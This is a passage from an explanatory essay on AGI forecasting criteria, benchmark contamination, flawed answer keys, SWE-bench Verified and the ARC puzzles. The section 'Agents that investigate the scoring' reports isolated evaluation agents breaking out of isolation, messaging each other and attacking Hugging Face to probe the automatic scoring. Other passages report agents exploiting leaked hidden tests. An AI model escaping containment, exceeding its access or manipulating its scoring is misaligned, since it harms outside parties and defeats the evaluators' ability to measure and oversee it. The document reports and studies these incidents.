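The computer would then have a 52% chance of meeting the voting condition at least once in three trials, but only a 1% chance of meeting it in all three. The rules also don't require the judges to know anything about AI, although Kapor assumes a capable judge in his argument.

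When news outlets announced in 2014 that Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, the Daily Dot asked whether Kapor now owed Kurzweil the money from their bet. He did not, partly because Goostman's conversations had lasted only five minutes. In May 2020, Barnett turned the bet into a question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, on Metaculus, which collects and combines its users' forecasts. A similar market on Manifold, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, counts only an announcement by the Long Now Foundation, so passing a test run by anyone else would not settle it.

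### "Weakly general AI"

The bet relies on a single test, whereas Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, which opened on 18 January 2020, requires one system to pass four. The question doesn't state which ability each clause is meant to test, but the choice of tests makes this fairly clear.

| Test | What the system must do | Ability it seems to stand for |
|---|---|---|
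| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver prize | Conversation |
| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90% on a "robust" version, such as WinoGrande | Common sense |
| SAT mathematics | Match the 75th percentile of students on an exam from about 2015 to 2020, using images of the pages | Mathematical reasoning |
| *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game | Explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play, using the screen and normal controls | Learning a new task from experience |

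The question's title originally included "artificial general intelligence", and an old link to the Metaculus page still contains the phrase. "Weakly general" is a more modest description of the same four tests, but Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) still described the question as being about the "first AGI". The criteria also describe every task as easy for a typical college-educated person, although three-quarters of SAT candidates don't reach the required SAT mark.

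Nobody had ever won the Loebner silver prize, and the contest had dropped its panel of judges the year before the question opened, so nobody could settle the conversation clause by waiting for a winner. Whoever settles it has to decide which test would be good enough, including how long it should last and who should judge it.

The Winograd clause in the Metaculus question was nearly out of date when the question opened, because RoBERTa had scored 90.1% on the original 273 sentences two months earlier. The clause was still unmet because it asked for a "robust" version, and the same model scored only 79.1% on WinoGrande. But a harder set of pronoun questions is not necessarily a better measure of common sense. In their 2022 retrospective, Kocijan and colleagues urged caution about using one problem as a proxy for another, which the Metaculus clause still does by using pronoun questions to measure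 common sense.

The SAT clause has changed. Older copies allowed a system to have "less than ten SAT exams" in its training data, though it could train on any number of other mathematics problems. This limit guarded against contamination, so a system had to apply mathematics it had learned elsewhere to an exam it had hardly seen.

The limit was very hard to apply to language models, which learn from huge collections of web pages that developers seldom disclose. One user of the Manifold market on weak AGI guessed that every current model had seen SAT questions, and that nobody would bother to remove them "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria". Forecasters still quoted the limit in 2024, but the question no longer includes it. Metaculus probably removed it because outsiders couldn't check it and ordinary language models would never have met it.

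Removing the limit made the question's conditions easier to meet without any change in AI. It also changed what the clause measures, because a system may now have trained on the exam it takes. Someone who had forecast a late date because of the limit could lose points even though they had been right about its effect.

The *Montezuma's Revenge* test comes closest to Chollet's definition of intelligence, which is based on how efficiently a system learns, and some forecasters consider it the most important of the four tests. It limits practice on the game to 100 hours, but developers could first train a system on many similar games, and a language model's training data may include guides that describe every room.

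### "General AI"

A few months later, Matthew Barnett wrote a more demanding question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), which also required one system to pass four tests. Manifold's copy of the question, which has the same title, gives an older version of the criteria in full.

| Test | What the system must do | Ability it seems to stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Turing test | Pass a two-hour test in which participants can also send images and audio | Conversation with judges who are trying to expose it |
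| Model car | Assemble a 1:8 scale Ferrari or something equivalent from written instructions, using suitable robot hardware | Physical skill and planning |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Average at least 90% across the subjects | Expert knowledge in many fields |
| APPS, a programming benchmark | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems at the first attempt | Writing working programs |

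The question opened on 23 August 2020. MMLU appeared that September and APPS in May 2021, so the clauses that use them must have been added later. People who made forecasts in the first weeks were predicting a different threshold from the current one.

The Turing test is adversarial in that the judges must ask difficult questions that favour the humans and try to unmask the machine. This corrects a flaw in the 1991 Loebner contest, which barred judges from using "trickery or guile". But the clause has no pass mark. It requires a system that can "reliably" pass, yet a single demonstration is enough if the Metaculus administrators think the test was well designed.

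The model car requirement adds physical work, which the earlier question left out. It can also delay a "yes", because a system that could do every office job but couldn't control a robot would transform the economy without meeting the criteria. A company could meet the requirement with a robot trained specifically to build model cars, as long as the robot was part of the same system.

The older criteria required at least 75% in every MMLU subject as well as the 90% average. *Forecasting AGI*, a blog post of February 2025, still quotes this minimum, but it is missing from the copy that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* saved in March 2026. Without it, a system that averages 95% in 54 subjects could get every question wrong in the other three and still average 90%:

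(54 × 95% + 3 × 0%) / 57 = 90%

No real system is likely to have such a strange profile. A minimum could also exclude a system that knew the material if a subject's answer key had many mistakes. But the minimum was the only part of the clause that required breadth in every subject.

The programming clause is the most carefully written. Its rule about first attempts matters because programs can easily generate many answers. A system with a 37% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a probability of 1 − 0.63⁵, or about 90%, of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. Counting the best of five attempts would therefore have allowed a much weaker system to pass.

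The criteria can also be met without anyone running the tests, through either a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system could meet every clause or a majority vote of Barnett and two AI experts he chooses. This makes the question easier to settle, since few companies will want to build a model Ferrari just for a forecasting question. But it also brings back some of the reliance on interested parties and expert opinion that a fixed threshold is supposed to remove. A remark like Huang's would still not be enough, because it doesn't mention the criteria.

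Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a market on whether the system that settles Barnett's question will be too narrow for the market's creator to call it AGI. Bettors put the chance at 76%. If the remaining 24% replaced the 70% in the earlier example, a 60% forecast on the threshold would imply only an 18% chance of general AI. The market's estimate is unreliable because it has had very few bettors and depends on one person's opinion, but forecasts on the main question can't be used to get a better one.

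### The dispute over "unified"

Both Metaculus questions require a "single unified software system". The system must be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe its progress while it plays a game or builds a model. The stated purpose is to exclude a system "cobbled together" from specialised parts, in favour of one "applicable to many problems".

Critics reply that developers could train one neural network on all four tasks. It would have no separate game-playing part, because the same parameters would produce its exam answers and its game moves, but it might be useless at anything else. Its explanations could also be unrelated to how it reached its answers. The designers of the Winograd schemas left explanations out because they didn't know how to mark them, and the Metaculus questions don't provide a method either.

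Defenders answer that the tests are so different that any single system able to pass them all would be general enough to do many other things. They read the clause as excluding systems trained only for the four tests. They also point out that nobody seems to be building the narrow system the critics describe.

The critics are right about the wording, which restricts how developers put a system together but not what they train it on. The phrase "applicable to many problems" gives the defenders some support, but nobody has specified how many problems or how a judge would check.

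The defenders treat passing all four tests as evidence of general ability, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the system was built. Suppose a system without general ability has a 20% chance of passing each test. If those chances are independent, it will pass all four only about once in 625 attempts (0.2⁴), so a pass would be impressive. But if training on the tests leads it to pass either all of them or none, it will pass all four 20% of the time, and the four tests provide no more evidence than one. Passing all four would be good evidence of generality if developers built the system for other purposes, but much weaker evidence if they built it to pass the tests.

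Neither side's argument deals very well with the middle case of a model that can already do many things and is then fine-tuned for the test. The software designer Andy Matuschak was "pretty confident" that a specially fine-tuned version of GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023, could already meet every condition for "weakly general AI" except the video game, for which it was too slow. He also considered the ordinary GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI". Fine-tuning such a model differs from training an empty network on four tasks, but the resolution criteria don't distinguish between the two. Choosing the tasks after the developers had finished training would do more to exclude narrow systems than requiring the system to be "unified".

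Critics accept that the Turing test, unlike the other three, is not a narrow task, which limits their argument. A good judge can ask about anything, including how to play an unfamiliar game. A long and difficult enough conversation covers much of what the other tests are meant to check.

### A long, informed, adversarial Turing test

Barnett's next question relied on conversation alone. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) opened on 19 July 2022, and Barnett recommended it as a clearer definition of AGI than an earlier question that people had been citing. It defines each word in the title:

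- A *long* test has the AI communicate with the judges for at least two consecutive hours.
- In an *informed* test, the judges and the human competitors all have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails.
- In an *adversarial* test, the judges do their best to unmask the AI, and the human competitors do their best to show that they are human.

These conditions fix several faults of earlier contests. Expert judges would know to try Weintraub's gibberish or repeat a question. The rule for the human competitors excludes players like the one who told a Loebner judge "I need oil". Having only one test removes the dispute over unified systems, but it also leaves out physical skill.

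The question also has a pass mark, which the earlier Turing-test clauses lacked. At least half of the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human competitors. How strict this is depends on how many humans take part. The table shows how an AI would do if judges could not tell it from a person and its place in each judge's ranking was therefore random.

| Human competitors | Number the AI must outrank | Judges who would rank it high enough, on average | Judges required |
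|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 83% | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 82% | 50% |

With one human competitor and an odd number of judges, even a perfect imitation would pass only about half the time. An AI competing against five humans could still pass if half of the judges correctly picked it as the least human, three times as many as would pick it by guessing. The Kurzweil-Kapor rules are stricter on this point because the computer has to do at least as well as two of the three people.

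An intelligent system could also fail for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Most companies train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on making chemical weapons, and an expert judge might recognise the style of the refusal. Somebody would also have to build or adapt a system for the test, and a company with a very capable model might see no reason to.

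About 175 people have made forecasts on this question, compared with about 1,800 on Barnett's question about "general AI".

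## Exam questions in the training data and scoring that can be exploited, 2020 to 2026

The forecasters took two of their thresholds from exams, the SAT and MMLU's multiple-choice questions. Like the forecasters, AI developers liked exams largely because a computer can mark most of them, they cover a wide range of material, and people have a rough idea of how hard they are. Developers also adopted GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as a standard test of reasoning, and by June 2024 the best models scored over 95% on it. But published questions end up in training data, answer keys contain mistakes, and a system that can operate a computer may find ways to interfere with the marking.

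### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored around the top 10% on a simulated version of the bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* also put GPT-4 at the 90th percentile, and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, at the 10th. GPT-4 answered the multiple-choice questions, wrote the essays and completed a practical exercise.

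Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, argued that the 90th percentile came from the wrong comparison. It relied on figures for people who sat the exam in Illinois in February. Many of them had failed in July and were trying again, and they score much lower than candidates in general. Tech Brew (2024) and The Tech Tribune give his estimates for other groups:

| GPT-4 compared with | Percentile on the whole exam | Percentile on the essays |
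|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | About 90th | Not given |
| July candidates | About 69th | About 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 42nd |

GPT-4's score was 297 in every row, and only the group it was compared with changed. According to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez thought the fairest comparison was with first-time candidates, or with people who passed if the aim was to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first studied GPT-4's performance rejected his conclusion.

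Martínez's correction affects GPT-4's rank, but its score of 297 was still high enough to pass everywhere that uses the exam. As with Chollet's chess program, this success didn't imply the wider abilities an employer could assume a law graduate has.

### How test questions reach the training data

Public test questions almost inevitably end up in the text that developers use to train models, according to *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026). Exact copies are the easiest to remove, and developers commonly delete documents that share long runs of words with a test. This misses reworded or translated questions, as well as discussions that explain an answer without repeating the question.

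Developers can raise a model's benchmark score without training it on any of the benchmark's questions. They may train it on thousands of similar problems, or try several versions and keep whichever scores best. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing", to distinguish it from training on the test itself. Benchmaxxing is harder to condemn than training on the test, since pupils also learn by practising on similar problems, but it can raise the score more than the skill being tested.

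*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added copies of a mathematics test to the training data of small models. With just one copy, a model predicted the test's text better than any amount of training without the test should have allowed. The advantage shrank when the models had to write long solutions or when the researchers made the models' word choices more random, probably because either change makes it easier to stray from a memorised answer. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, so the effect may differ in the far larger models that people use.

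### A new exam of the same difficulty

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured how much contamination had inflated GSM8K scores by creating a matching exam, GSM1k. Their employer, Scale AI, had people read three GSM8K problems each and write new ones that took a similar number of steps, without help from any language model. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed a check in which somebody else solved them without seeing the answer, and 1,375 of those passed a final audit. The team then discarded 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with larger numbers.

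A drop in scores would mean nothing if the new problems were harder, so the researchers checked this in several ways:

- They showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k and paid them to find the odd one out. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- They gave people 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could. The average was 4.07 for GSM8K and 4.36 for GSM1k, so the new problems may have been slightly easier.
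- They tested two models from before GSM8K's publication, which could not have trained on it. These did about equally well on both.

The worst-affected models scored about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, but the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Chance alone could produce a difference of about three points between exams of this size for a model that gets about 80% right, so the 8-point drops are real, but differences of a point or two aren't worth interpreting.

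Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for the leading models' results. The models' developers might have kept the test out of the training data more carefully, or the models might have become good enough at arithmetic that having seen the questions made no difference. The researchers favoured the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score did not drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

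They also tested whether memorisation explained the drops, by measuring how readily each model would generate the text of GSM8K. Models that generated it more readily tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36, which accounts for about 13% of the variation. One of the models with the most inflated scores showed little sign of having memorised the questions. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded each step of a solution, and it may have learned from the grader what good GSM8K solutions look like. Another group's models had been trained on a few GSM8K questions but showed almost no inflation.

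Even models with inflated GSM8K scores could do some arithmetic. Phi-2's score dropped by 6 points on the new problems, but it still solved more than half of them.

### Changing the names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, used a less laborious method. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. A system that can work out the answer to a problem should solve all 50 versions. In other versions, the team added clauses that required extra steps, or a remark that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer.

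| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data. The second and third columns only weakly support this. A score of 88% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about six points either way, so Phi-3.5-mini's drop could largely be due to which 100 problems the researchers happened to choose. Almost all of the 25 models did better on the originals, but they all took the same 100 problems, so if those were slightly easier than their variants, every model's score would drop. Two pairs of related models also have identical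 scores on the new versions, to the decimal place, despite different scores on the originals, which is probably a mistake in the published results.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the comparison on 20 of the models with a method that allows for this:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b·V + c·γ + u

Here P is the chance of a correct answer, V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and u is the difficulty of the template. γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the question, so it grows with the number of digits. A negative b means the model does worse on new versions than their difficulty and their numbers can explain.

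Without the γ term, only 8 of the 20 models had a statistically significant change. The new versions also used larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had thought the difference too small to matter. Allowing for the larger numbers removed the effect in four of those eight models. Długosz and colleagues found just two models for which they could offer no explanation except memorised patterns. Their results don't rule out small effects in the other models, since a test with only 100 templates could easily miss them.

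In 2025 Desi Ivanova and two other researchers also argued that several of the original results were not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results would not be significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but replied that someone who understands a school problem should get every version right, so any variation between versions is evidence against understanding. Their standard seems too strict, because people who understand arithmetic also make mistakes, though probably fewer than these models did.

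The irrelevant remarks are stronger evidence of a weakness. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. School problems seldom include unneeded numbers, so using every number is a good shortcut on GSM8K, but it fails when such a remark is added. This weakness has more to do with shortcuts than with contamination, because a model could learn this one from any collection of school problems.

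### Repeats on newer models

GPT-4o's score hardly moved when the names and numbers changed, so for the best models this gap had nearly closed by 2024. Researchers have since found gaps by changing more than names and numbers. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) reports that every model tested did notably worse on altered GSM8K problems, especially when an added sentence changed the calculation. *GSM-SEM* (2026) changes the meaning of the problems, and all 14 model settings did significantly worse, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and versions of GPT-5. Such a drop may show only that the new problems are harder, unless someone has tested their difficulty on people, as Zhang and colleagues did.

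To compare the effects of different kinds of change, Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, expanded the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic into 4,473 tests and gave them to four models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The stronger models coped well with rewording, spelling mistakes and odd formatting. All four often failed when a problem came with contradictory instructions, such as an order to disregard part of it. They also often failed when a problem rested on an impossible premise, calculating an answer instead of objecting. The contradictory instructions may not test mathematics, because a model that obeys the wrong instruction might still be able to solve the problem.

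None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. The evidence up to then suggests that rewording alone no longer causes good models to make many more errors on school mathematics. Their remaining weakness is mostly that they tend to answer badly posed questions without objecting.

### Models that recite the test

Another way to look for contamination is to hide part of a question and ask the model to supply it. A model can work out the right answer to a multiple-choice question, but not the exact wording of a wrong one. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that leading commercial models can reconstruct missing MMLU options far more often than chance would predict. *KMMMU* (2026), a test built from less famous Korean exams, gave three leading models the first 35% of each question and asked for the rest, but found no strong evidence that they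 had memorised the questions.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, published in November 2026, reports the most extreme results. The researchers gave four Chinese base models, which have had no further training as assistants, a few solved examples and a question from each of 20 benchmarks, then let them keep writing. Some wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if a model reproduced the whole question and its answer exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and copied a spelling mistake from the original. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9%.

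The researchers then marked every leaked question as wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which took it from first place to last among the four, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. This adjustment is harsher than it looks, because it also removes questions that the model could have answered without having seen them. Dividing the adjusted score by the share of questions that had not leaked gives ERNIE's accuracy on those alone:

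| Benchmark | Questions leaked | Original score | Score with leaked questions marked wrong | Accuracy on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |

ERNIE did nearly as well on the questions it had not recited. It may have the skills, or it may have memorised those questions too without writing them out word for word. The leak means nobody can tell which from the score, but it doesn't prove the score is false. Only new questions could settle it, as they did for Phi-2.

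### Mistakes in the answer key

A system can answer a question correctly and still lose marks if the answer key is wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) introduced MMLU-Redux, a sample of MMLU questions that people checked by hand, tracing each to its original source where possible. They labelled each faulty question by type of error, but the labels did not make it easy to correct the rest of MMLU automatically.

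The usual estimate is that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error. These errors change what a system must know to reach the forecasters' 90% threshold. Let e be the share of faulty questions, p the share of sound questions that a system gets right, and q its chance of matching the key on a faulty one. Then

score = (1 − e)p + eq

so a system that scores 90% must have p = (0.90 − 0.065q) / 0.935.

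| How often the system matches the key on faulty questions | Sound questions it must get right to score 90% | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 96.3% | 93.5% |
| A quarter of the time, as by guessing among four options | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Half the time | 92.8% | 96.8% |
| Always | 89.3% | 100% |

The calculation assumes that the checked sample represents all of MMLU and that the errors are spread evenly, so averaging by subject or by question gives the same result. It also treats every kind of error alike. If the key is wrong, a knowledgeable system should almost never match it. If the wording is vague or two options are right, it may match the key half the time. To score 90%, such a system therefore probably has to answer between 93% and 96% of the sound questions correctly.

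The last row describes a system that has memorised the answer key, including its mistakes. It needs less knowledge to reach a given score than a system that has not memorised the key, and only a system that has memorised it can reach 100%. Scores in the high nineties on MMLU would therefore be a reason to suspect contamination.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Programming benchmarks appear to avoid faulty answer keys, because a computer can run a program to test whether it works. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a system a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the project's code from before anyone fixed the bug. The system writes a fix without seeing the tests for it. Some of these tests check that the bug is gone, and others check that nothing else has broken.

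Some of SWE-bench's tests rejected good fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its problems, with three engineers reviewing each one. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented 500 problems that had passed the review. Developers soon made this set a standard measure of how well AI could program.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers had re-examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the bug report never mentioned. One test required a function named "get_annotation", so a working fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features,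 often because the original programmer had fixed several bugs at once and the problem described only one.

About 82 of the full 500 problems (16%) are faulty, which limits honest scores to about 84%, the score of a system that solves every sound problem and no faulty one. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, and progress had slowed to six points in six months.

A system can pass tests with such faults if its training data included the project's later code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added six points to its score. On one of them, from the web-development project Django, the hidden tests required a setting named "edit_only" that wasn't in the task description. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django added this setting in about version 4.1. OpenAI then used another model to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for knowledge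 of the benchmark, and all three could reproduce parts of it. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini wrote out the bug report and the exact fix.

Tests can also pass a wrong program, because they check only a limited number of inputs and its errors may affect others. If the copy of the project includes its later history, an agent can look up the real fix and submit it. OpenAI's audit would mostly have missed these faults, because the engineers looked only at problems that o3 had trouble passing, and these faults produce undeserved passes.

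OpenAI competed with other companies on the benchmark it was abandoning, so its criticism alone might not be enough evidence. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, also labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer leaks and no case of a model reproducing a whole fix.

Newer benchmarks for agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer, already show similar signs. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports on 89 programming tasks that researchers altered slightly, such as by requiring lowercase file names. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks were harder. A different benchmark provides more direct evidence. In 23% of its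 attempts, a Kimi K3.1 agent stated rules from the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions, which its predecessor never did. When researchers rewrote a task to contradict one of these rules, the agent kept following the old rule.

### Choosing which scores to publish

Chatbot Arena uses questions from the public instead of a fixed set. A user types a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings like those used in chess. Memorised answers help a model little there, but the ratings can mislead in another way.

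According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site let a small group of companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period that the researchers studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual chess scale, a model with a lead of D points should win a share of votes equal to

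1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

which is 64% for a lead of 100 points, when two equal models would win 50% each.

Some of that gain can be genuine, since one of the ten versions may be better. But every rating depends partly on luck, so choosing the highest also favors the luckiest version. The researchers confirmed on the real site that submitting several versions helped even when the models were identical or nearly so. The same would happen with any benchmark if a company ran it repeatedly and announced its best result. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that developers can fit their models to the kinds of request popular on the site.

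### Agents that investigate the scoring

An agent with access to a computer can also try to influence the score directly. In July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking skills, about 1,200 agents that it had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked. The Decoder had described the incident as an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR, which evaluates AI systems, read the agents' messages and reasoning, but there was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools they considered unreliable.

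Many of the agents were mistakenly given impossible tasks, which gave them a reason to try to manipulate the scoring. If they had succeeded, the benchmark would have recorded passes on tasks that nobody could do. The agents did show considerable hacking skill, but the score would not have measured it. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents at the major AI companies, so evaluators can't treat this as one company's accident. They need to examine what an agent did as well as its score.

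### Hidden, new and unsolved problems

Evaluators can avoid much of this by keeping their questions secret or writing new ones. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the hidden-option test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three models guessed the missing options much less often in newly generated questions than in those from existing benchmarks.

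New questions are expensive to write and can leak as soon as somebody publishes them. Secret questions still have to reach the company whose model is being tested, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledged when they sent GSM1k to commercial models. Secrecy also hides mistakes, since outsiders could find the errors in MMLU only because the questions were public. Neither new questions nor secret ones stop an agent from tampering with the scoring.

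Unsolved mathematical problems do better on nearly all these counts. Their answers can't leak because nobody has them yet, and a proof is right or wrong whoever wrote it. By July 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when certain algebraic transformations can be reversed, in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month. The problem, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have versions that the computer program Lean can check line by line.

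The models had read a great deal of related mathematics, as has any mathematician who solves such a problem. A system without mathematical ability would almost never produce a correct proof of this kind, so even one is strong evidence of skill. Memorisation might explain GSM8K scores, but it could not explain these results.

They are much less informative about reliability. A company that tries its model on a thousand open problems and announces the ten it solves has found ten real proofs, but readers can't work out the success rate unless the company also reports the failures. People may also have helped the model or chosen problems that suited it. Few of the other abilities that exams are supposed to certify can be tested this way. No program can check legal advice line by line, for example.

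## Tests of learning something new: the ARC series, 2019 to 2026

Unsolved mathematical problems make good tests partly because no machine can have trained on the answers. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, tried to design a test with the same advantage, using small visual puzzles that most people find easy. Each puzzle has its own rule, which a machine has to work out on the spot.

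### Chollet's definition

Chollet contrasts two old ideas of AI. In 1968 Marvin Minsky defined it as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence in a person. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, wanted machines to do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand", as a later researcher paraphrased him. Under Minsky's definition, developers can "buy" success with training data or built-in knowledge, as they do in chess. Chollet therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills. In simplified form, his formula is

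Intelligence = average over tasks of [ w × D / (P + E) ]

Here w is the value the tester places on reaching a set level of skill at a task. D is how far the solution goes beyond what the system's preparation supplied, P is the relevant knowledge the system started with, and E is the relevant experience it gained from practice. If two systems learn a game equally well with the same D, but one needed five times as much knowledge and practice, that one gets a fifth of the credit. A program that already contains the solution has a D of zero and gets no credit, however well it plays. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, this one includes quantities that nobody can calculate in general.

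Chollet applied the idea, without the calculation, in a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The puzzles require only "core knowledge" that people have from early childhood, such as the fact that objects persist and that shapes can be inside one another. This keeps P low and similar for everyone. Each puzzle has only a few examples, which limits E. Each rule is new, which is meant to keep D high.

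The definition leaves out much of what people usually mean by intelligence. An experienced judge may learn new skills slowly but still reason very well about a case. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that intelligence in the everyday sense is only learning efficiency, but accepts such efficiency as one sign of it.

### One puzzle

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each pair made up of an input and its output. The solver works out the rule that turns the inputs into the outputs, then applies it to a new input. The answer counts only if every cell is right.

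In one puzzle from ConceptARC, a simpler collection in the same format, the example inputs contain several coloured shapes at different heights. Each output is the same grid with two of the shapes missing. The only simple rule that fits all the examples is that the highest and lowest shapes are removed. Removing the smallest shapes, or those of a certain colour, doesn't fit them all. The solver then gets a new grid, with different shapes in different places, and has to redraw it without the highest and lowest ones.

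People see these puzzles as pictures, but language models usually receive them as rows of digits, in which each digit from 0 to 9 stands for a colour.

### From program search to o3

The first ARC contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a method called program search, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run later contests. The winning program's developer wrote a library of small operations on grids, such as reflecting the grid or cropping it to one shape. The program tried sequences of these operations until one turned every example input into the right output, then ran that sequence on the new grid. A computer can try all million three-step sequences from a library of 100 operations. But much of the skill was the developer's, because the program couldn't solve a puzzle that needed an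 operation the developer hadn't thought of.

Language models did even worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, although developers had spent much of those four years training bigger models on more data. The first big improvement came from test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on a puzzle's examples before answering it. This method produced the top score of 53.5% in the 2024 contest, where the grand prize required 85%.

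In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Chollet reported the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The cost estimates below include a later revision.

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Program search, 2020 | About 20% | Not given |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 5% | Not given |
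| Test-time training, 2024 | 53.5% | Not given |
| o3 preview, 6 attempts at each puzzle | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts at each puzzle | 87.5% | $4,560 |
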